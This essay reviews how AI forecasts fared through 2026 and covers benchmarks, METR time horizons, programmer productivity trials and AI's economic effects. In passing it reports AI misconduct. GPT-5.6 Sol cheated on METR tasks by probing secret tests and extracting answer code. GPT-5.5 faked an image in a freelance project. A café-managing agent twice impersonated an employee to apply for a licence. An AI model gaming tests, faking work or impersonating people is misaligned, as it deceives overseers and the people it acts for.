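In August 2021, a month before Karnofsky published his three probabilities, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on two tests. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics, and the best score was 44%. The forecasters' median predictions for the end of June 2022 were 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. By then, the best models had reached 50.3% on MATH and 67.5% on MMLU. The forecasters had not expected a MATH score that high until 2025.

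In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Earlier that year, Christiano had put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over the superforecasters' by about seven to one, the ratio of the probabilities they gave.

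Kokotajlo did better in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay also from August 2021. It told the story of the next five years one year at a time, a method most forecasters avoid. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and useful AI assistants to arrive that year. He had also expected developers to stop competing on model size and to improve answers by running models for longer, in groups that check each other's output. All of that happened, and far more people use chatbots than he predicted.

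He was wrong about several other things. He thought new chip factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, and that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate ideological camps. He also expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. People look back at this essay partly because so much of it came true, and nobody can score a story as they would a probability. Still, he predicted that agents would follow chatbots by asking what developers would obviously try next, which anyone could have done in 2021.

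### How did forecasts for 2025 turn out?

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year, and 421 did. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

| Quantity, end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
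| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

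The benchmark forecasts were good, though the one for FrontierMath was less impressive than it looks in the table. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, so people who answered later had much less progress left to predict. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

Among the benchmarks, respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some respondents assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests invites scrutiny. Others didn't extrapolate the trend. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high but reasonably argued, since companies competed hard on that test and scores usually climb quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 80%, since the models it had tested could together solve 87%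 of the problems.

Revenue was almost double the forecast. Many respondents doubled or tripled the survey's figure, but that figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the three companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion a year by that December. Even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion, far too low, since revenue grew almost fivefold. The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Few had expected models to give amateurs much practical help with such weapons.

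These respondents were unusually bullish, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. That half gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. Accurate forecasts for one year are therefore limited evidence about longer timelines. Someone can predict next year's scores correctly and still expect HLMI to take decades, if they think benchmarks leave out most of what human workers do.

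### FrontierMath and the results of autumn 2026

In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, a panel that collects formal forecasts about AI. He scored 18 months of predictions up to October 2026, including his own answers.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
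| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests, and expected FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030. Revenue is the only item on which he may have been too optimistic. His median forecast was $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

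One of his mistakes is in the arithmetic. Benchmark scores tend to rise by equal ratios rather than equal numbers of points, so going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Near the top of the scale, a forecaster has to use the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have seen that the odds on FrontierMath had risen 34-fold from the 2% of late 2024. Another year like that would give 96%. Measured from o3's 24% instead, the odds had only doubled, and doubling them again would give 60%. The result depends heavily on the starting point, but both figures are well above 32%.

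Todd expected models to find it much harder to have a new idea than to solve FrontierMath problems, which have known answers. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had been even more sceptical. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who did predict such a result, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

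In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In early November, a research system from the organisation PSI, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a conjecture from 2008 about how much faster quantum computers can be. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that the system had the proof by the third day.

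The same month, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Their proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*.

Even forecasts made in 2026 underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In January, Cotra listed five things she was about 80% sure AI would still be unable to do by the end of the year. One was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. A forecast made with 80% confidence should fail one time in five, but nine months later AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

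### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score close to 100%. METR wanted a scale that would last longer. Its time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

METR first pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. A model then tries each task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

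P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, H is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply that b is about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. For a 99% chance, the task would have to be one that takes a person about half a minute, though estimates at such a high success rate depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

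A horizon of five hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them in minutes. The tasks are all of a similar kind, mostly software with results that a computer can check, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do half of all five-hour jobs.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
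| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours (range 8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No reliable figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that METR published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a doubling time of 3.6 months from the same update, which means about tenfold growth a year. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon had doubled every 212 days (about 3.3-fold growth a year), but counting only from 2024 it had doubled every 118 days (about 8.5-fold).

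### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains how she had arrived at the forecast.

She used a rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year, which turns 5 hours into 20 in a year, and added a little because recent progress might have been faster. A doubling time of 118 days would have given about 43 hours, and the 2025 pace of a doubling every three and a half months would have given 54. She concluded that the trend over the latest year would have been a better guide than the trend over the latest seven years.

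Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the previous record holder, and its time horizon was about 12 hours. Cotra no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of progress at that pace, AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. She now guessed that the true time horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of 2026, though it might not be possible to measure.

If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's result is at the top of her January range, well short of her March guess, and close to what the 118-day doubling time implied. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between, and the year isn't over. So far, though, extending the recent trend would have been more accurate than either her cautious January forecast or her March correction.

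### Why the measure is wearing out

METR can place a model on the scale only if it has tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) noted in February that the tasks behind its original results had mostly taken people eight hours or less. The task set used for Claude Opus 4.6 had 19 longer tasks, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. People had done only five of the 19 under test conditions, so METR estimated how long the rest would take. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, only five of 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. One more success or failure on such a task can move the result by hours.

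Because there are so few long tasks, the result also depends on how METR fits the curve. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its model that had inflated recent horizons much more than earlier ones, which lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12.

Models also cheat on tests, which can make their abilities hard to measure. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial answers to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR could not give a reliable figure for the model's time horizon because the result depended so heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts.

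ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human completion times matter. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the times could more than double or halve them. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend. Errors could affect the trend if METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, and outsiders can't check whether it did without more of its data.

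Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes may have come from using task length as the scale, but this doesn't explain the growth in 2026, which took place well above that range.

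Task length may stop being a meaningful concept for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a school test with 10,000 easy sums would take one person 83 hours, but it is 10,000 tasks of thirty seconds each. Debugging a program for an hour is different, because each step depends on the one before. Most months-long software projects fall in between, and a team can divide them up. If AI agents can divide them too, a system that reliably handles 80-hour pieces might make progress on a project of any length. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

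### Does the horizon describe real work?

For its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. Staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Two tasks are a small sample, and there was no earlier forecast to compare the results with, but the results suggest that the published horizon overstates what AI can do on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

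Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Extending METR's scale to September 2026 gives a time horizon of about 27 hours at 80% success, but the horizon for real work at the same success rate was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The gap is real, but its size is doubtful. Naam derived the 27 hours from an index that combines many other benchmarks, so METR did not measure it. An 80% success rate is also a hard standard to meet on everyday requests. If more than a fifth of what employees ask for is impossible or too vague for anyone to get right, no model can reach 80%, however short the tasks are. His data are better evidence that AI is still unreliable in ordinary use than that its progress on METR's tasks is an illusion.

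### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), comparing how fast each quantity had moved with the pace they had predicted. Overall, events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year's progress in the scenario was taking about a year and a half.

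Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted, but its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario had its leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when the real leader, Anthropic, was earning about $65 billion.

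Progress on time horizons was only 66% as fast as the curve published with *AI 2027*, but that graph contained an error, and progress was 4% faster than the underlying model actually implied. The published curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes that August, one reader thought this was strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve. The reader was right that the horizon would not reach four hours by the end of the year, but it reached three hours in April 2026, only about five months later than the curve predicted.

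Later data are closer to the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75% in July, and Todd put the range at 70% to 90% in October. The speedup of AI research from AI had been behind schedule in February, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers it several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario also described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so falling somewhat behind it doesn't show that they were overconfident.

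Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also expected too much. He had found it plausible that companies would reach an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 by greatly expanding reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours.

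### Who missed most, and why?

In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts did better. All three groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, where they were usually right to assume that things would go on much as before and that unusual trends would fade. They made the same assumption about AI. In 2022 they thought spending on training runs would level off, and they gave AI almost no chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal. Better-informed forecasters made a milder version of the same mistake. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra did much the same with time horizons.

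The misses are correlated, though. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improved mathematics, programming and METR's tasks at the same time, so a forecaster who underestimated that method got many questions wrong. Benchmark results are also more likely to surprise upward, because people choose tests that models are currently failing, and a score of 2% has little room to fall. Fewer people made formal forecasts about housework, chip factories or propaganda, and those who did often expected change too soon.

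Company leaders may have forecast well because they see unreleased models, though they also have an interest in sounding optimistic. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. Being wrong by a factor of three adds only a year to a six-month forecast, but it adds ten years to a five-year forecast.

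## Is this progress evidence that AI will transform the economy?

AI now solves famous mathematical problems, but the economy is not growing noticeably faster. Whether this counts against Karnofsky's forecast depends on three claims: that rising benchmark scores reflect general ability and not just skill at tests, that this ability lets AI do work people now get paid for, and that AI will do enough of that work to raise growth to about 30% a year, Cotra's standard for transformative AI.

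The first claim is well supported for tasks whose answers a computer can check. Evidence for the second is mixed but improving quickly. Nobody can test the third yet, because most businesses still use AI for only a small part of their work.

### From benchmarks to general ability

A model trained only to pass one test would improve at little else. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 40 benchmarks in many fields. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the index has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than it did before. Models have also improved at skills with less commercial value. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base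 difficulty.

Even so, benchmarks probably overstate the models' abilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that designers often choose problems that distinguish new models from old ones rather than compare models with human workers. Designers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and some developers train their models for particular tests.

METR's time horizon has two further problems as a guide to real jobs. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that if a model succeeds half the time at tasks of a given length, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Retrying helps only with the middle group. METR also measures task length by timing people who are new to the code. An employee who knows the code might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time, so a model that matches the newcomer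 may still be little use to that employee.

### Trials with programmers

Early controlled trials found that AI made programmers much faster. In one, programmers using AI built a basic web server 56% faster, but that task is unlike most software work and resembles many examples in the models' training data. Studies at companies found gains of 14% to 51%, but they measured output in lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can increase both without anyone getting more done.

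*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems. The researchers paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted that the tasks would take almost 40% less time with AI.

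The slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, fewer than half had used the code editor before, and their projects had unusually high standards. With the margin of error, tasks took between 2% and 39% longer. The more lasting result is that experienced programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust surveys on the subject.

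METR has since tried several other ways of measuring the effect.

| Evidence | People | Method | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 programmers | Random assignment | Tasks took 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
| From August 2025, returning programmers | 10 | Random assignment | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| From August 2025, new programmers | 47 | Random assignment | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
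| January 2026 | 7 METR staff | An AI estimated how long their tasks would have taken without AI | 1.5 to 13 times faster |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Their own estimates | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |

The second trial probably understates the benefit, because it was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR (2026) found that many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially as the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

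The figures for METR's own staff, by contrast, err on the high side. They come from 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code, a programming agent. METR (2026) treats them as a soft upper limit because they cover only tasks that people chose to give to AI, and people might not have done some of those tasks at all if the work had taken longer.

For the same reason, the survey covered value as well as speed. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but if the chart hardly matters, their work is not much more valuable. METR (2026) looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

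These results suggest that AI slowed some experts down in early 2025 and probably sped most programmers up by 2026, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. Programming is also the work that AI does best.

### Paid projects and messy jobs

The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test because it gives AI whole jobs. It consists of 240 projects from the freelance market, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours and $140,000 of human work, or about 25 hours and $600 each. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

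When the index came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer agents also had better software tools and a second agent that criticised their drafts, so not all of the gain came from the model. But employers can use those tools too, and a sixfold rise in that time is fast for work of this kind.

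Models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizon is therefore a poor guide to which freelance projects models can complete.

AI judges greatly overestimated success rates. An automated judge rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as successful, whereas people rated 6.3% as successful. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to see that it was crude.

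GDPval is OpenAI's test of office tasks from 44 professions. When it came out in September 2025, human graders preferred the best models' work to that of experienced professionals about 40% of the time. Wiblin reports that AI graders now prefer the professionals' work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the use of AI graders makes the size of the lead doubtful.

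*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use well-defined, largely self-contained tasks, while real jobs also involve working out what needs doing and finding the relevant information. Epoch AI therefore tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as it would judge its staff's work. The best two models met an average of 65% of the requirements, which was not enough to replace anyone. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher tried to hand over.

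Results are worse still when AI has to run something for months. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent found an electricity supplier, hired two baristas and managed them by text message. It also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and twice impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence. In two months the café sold about $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The balance of a San Francisco shop run by another agent fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new cafés and shops lose money under human managers too, so the mistakes are better evidence of the agents' weaknesses than the losses are.

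On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that simulates a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files, Fable 5 fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. Wiblin describes progress on such work as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". There is no common scale for tidy and messy tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap in AI performance between them is shrinking. The results are consistent both with forecasts that the gap will close in two years and with forecasts that it will take twenty.

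### Can AI replace workers if it doesn't learn on the job?

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, proposed that one reason for the gap is that language models don't improve with experience on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts and choose clips, and rated their work five out of ten. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed what worked and improved over months, whereas a model loses what it has learned about his preferences when the session ends.

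He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt and then leaves written notes for the next. No student will learn to play from the notes, however good they are. He thought that if AI had stopped improving in mid-2025, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. He gave an even chance that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032.

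Ryan Greenblatt replied that the difference is one of degree. People learn at work by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, and reinforcement learning works in much the same way. Models are worse at judging their own results and need many more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He also thought lack of learning was not what held AI back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, programming agents failed at three-hour tasks because they got confused, not because they lacked months of experience.

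Later events support Greenblatt on that point. Programming agents became widely useful at the end of 2025, and Wiblin could see no progress on learning on the job that would explain it. Larger models and more reinforcement learning had been enough. But programming suits a worker with no memory unusually well, because much of what a newcomer needs to know is already written in the code. Patel's argument is still a plausible explanation for what happened at the café.

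This argument is also about when AI will transform the economy, not whether it will. Patel expects AI's value to jump suddenly once models can learn on the job, because every copy could share what the others had learned. Kokotajlo commented that their only serious disagreement was about when models will be able to learn this way, which he gave a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028.

### How widely do people use AI?

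Nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) describes this as faster than the spread of personal computers or the internet at a similar stage. Near-daily use has more than doubled since then, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026).

Businesses are using AI less intensively than these figures suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives, also found that use was widespread but light. The executives believed that AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived, as in METR's first trial.

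Revenue is harder to explain away, because customers have to pay. In the six months before Wiblin's July episode, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at a rate that would multiply it eightfold in a year, probably faster than any industry of that size had ever grown. Anthropic's margin on answering users' requests had also risen from 38% to over 70% in a year, which suggests the companies were not simply selling at a loss. The price of renting an H100 chip, a 2022 model, had risen by half since December, even though the world's supply of computing power was tripling every year.

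All this is good evidence that AI does some real work. It is weaker evidence of how much it does, because some customers are still experimenting, and companies can pay for a tool for a year or two before they find out whether it helps.

AI revenue can grow very fast for years and still be small compared with the whole economy. The two companies' revenue of $100 billion a year is 0.3% of American GDP, which is roughly $33 trillion. If AI revenue tripled every year, it would be about 0.9% of GDP in 2027, 2.7% in 2028 and 8% in 2029, so almost no effect would be visible in GDP until 2028. The calculation is crude, since much of the revenue comes from abroad and some replaces other spending, but it shows why ordinary GDP growth in 2026 doesn't trouble defenders of short timelines.

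### What has happened to jobs?

Freelance work should show AI's effects early, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through more than two million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became about 8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. Clients seem to have started treating freelancers as more interchangeable.

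A fall of 7% over more than three years is modest for a market where AI should have the clearest advantage. Some new work has also appeared. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours, though both companies benefit from that conclusion.

In the wider economy, Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects, mainly on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Employment may not fall even where AI does a lot of useful work. The economist Ilian Mihov gives the example of radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace. Hospitals now want more of them, because AI lets each one read more scans. Steady employment does suggest, however, that AI is not yet doing many whole jobs.

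### Why GDP has hardly moved

So far, AI has affected GDP mainly through construction. In the third quarter of 2026, American spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that this building has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. About three quarters of the spending goes on imports, which add to other countries' output. Including the accompanying stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raises his estimate to about 0.6%.

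Furman had earlier calculated a better-known figure that gives a different impression. He found that the American economy would barely have grown in early 2025 if one left out investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). But he simply subtracted that investment, without removing the imports or allowing for the lower interest rates and extra spending elsewhere that the economy would have had without the boom.

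Neither figure is evidence for or against the third claim, because building a data centre adds the same amount to demand whether its computers do useful work or sit idle. Transformation would have to show up in productivity, which is output per hour of work. Furman finds the signs of a productivity gain from AI "debatable and not large".

American productivity grew faster than usual from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2026, averaging 2.1% a year. In the Chinese news report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), 冯 (2026) quotes Furman as crediting AI with perhaps half a percentage point of this in total. Mihov, in the same report, finds no "AI miracle" in the figures for 2024 and 2025, and thinks efficiency fell in 2026 after allowing for the amount of equipment and labour. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the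 apparent boom disappears after adjustments for the business cycle.

Imas is more optimistic in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, and in March 2026 saw the first signs of AI in newly revised figures. But *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a few industries account for most of the improvement. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the national change. Carollo and colleagues add that the improvement mostly began before generative AI had spread. On balance, the evidence suggests that AI has had a small effect, which economists cannot yet separate from the effects of other causes.

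Simple arithmetic also suggests a small effect. By Todd's figures, people were doing 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025. If those tasks were of typical length and AI saved a fifth of the time on them, it would save about 1.1% of all working time. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT, that is under 0.4% a year. Richmond Fed economists cite a similar argument by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that the tasks suited to the models of the time were unlikely to produce very large gains for the whole economy. His conclusion depends on which tasks AI can do, and that list has grown a great deal since 2024.

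### Will adoption take decades?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy slowly, even if it keeps improving quickly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long chain of causes between a new ability and its effect on society. An invention affects society only once people deploy it, and deployment depends on laws, liability, habits and the way organisations work. Most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a more intelligent system cannot remove them by redesigning itself. Similarly, factories that switched from steam to electricity gained little for decades, until their owners rebuilt them around small motors placed wherever they were needed.

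Their argument explains the evidence of 2026 well, and Furman's estimates illustrate the gap they describe. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his 35-person White House office did. He has also calculated that AI has added little to GDP. Both can be true if few offices have reorganised in that way. He divides companies into three groups: the majority, which hardly use AI; those that are spending time learning to use it and are less productive for a while; and perhaps 10% that have worked out how to gain a lot from it. As firms move from one group to the next, their productivity first dips and then rises. He expects annual growth in American productivity to increase from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

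There are two good replies. First, AI doesn't need new wiring or a new factory. It arrives through computers people already own, and Stewart reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. The record on adoption and revenue so far fits a fast spread better than one over decades.

Second, adoption may be slow because of what AI still can't do. Patel thinks large companies have changed so little because it is hard to get work like an employee's out of current models, not because managers are cautious. In his view, companies have to redesign their procedures around the models' weaknesses. A system that could read a firm's files, ask questions and learn the job would need no such redesign, just as companies regularly take on new employees without reorganising.

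The two sides differ mainly on whether institutions or missing abilities are holding back adoption. If institutions are the obstacle, better models will speed up adoption only a little. If AI still lacks necessary abilities, adoption could be slow until it gains them and then very fast. On either view, laws and liability would slow the spread of AI in medicine or aviation, but not in most office work.

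### How much work would AI have to do?

Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, also expects a longer wait, but for a different reason. He thinks large economic effects will require AI to automate work across the economy, and that this takes far more than the ability to do research.

A simple model shows why. Suppose AI does a share s of all work at no cost, the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, and people move to the tasks that remain. Output can then rise by a factor of at most

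1 / (1 − s)

If AI takes over half of all work in ten years, output doubles, which adds about 7% a year to growth. Growth of 30% a year for ten years multiplies output almost fourteenfold, so AI would have to do 93% of the work. Proving theorems and writing software make up far less than 93% of the economy. The rest includes care, construction and management, for which there is much less training data. Patel quotes a thought experiment from Mechanize about the need for such data, which holds that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, even with enough computing power.

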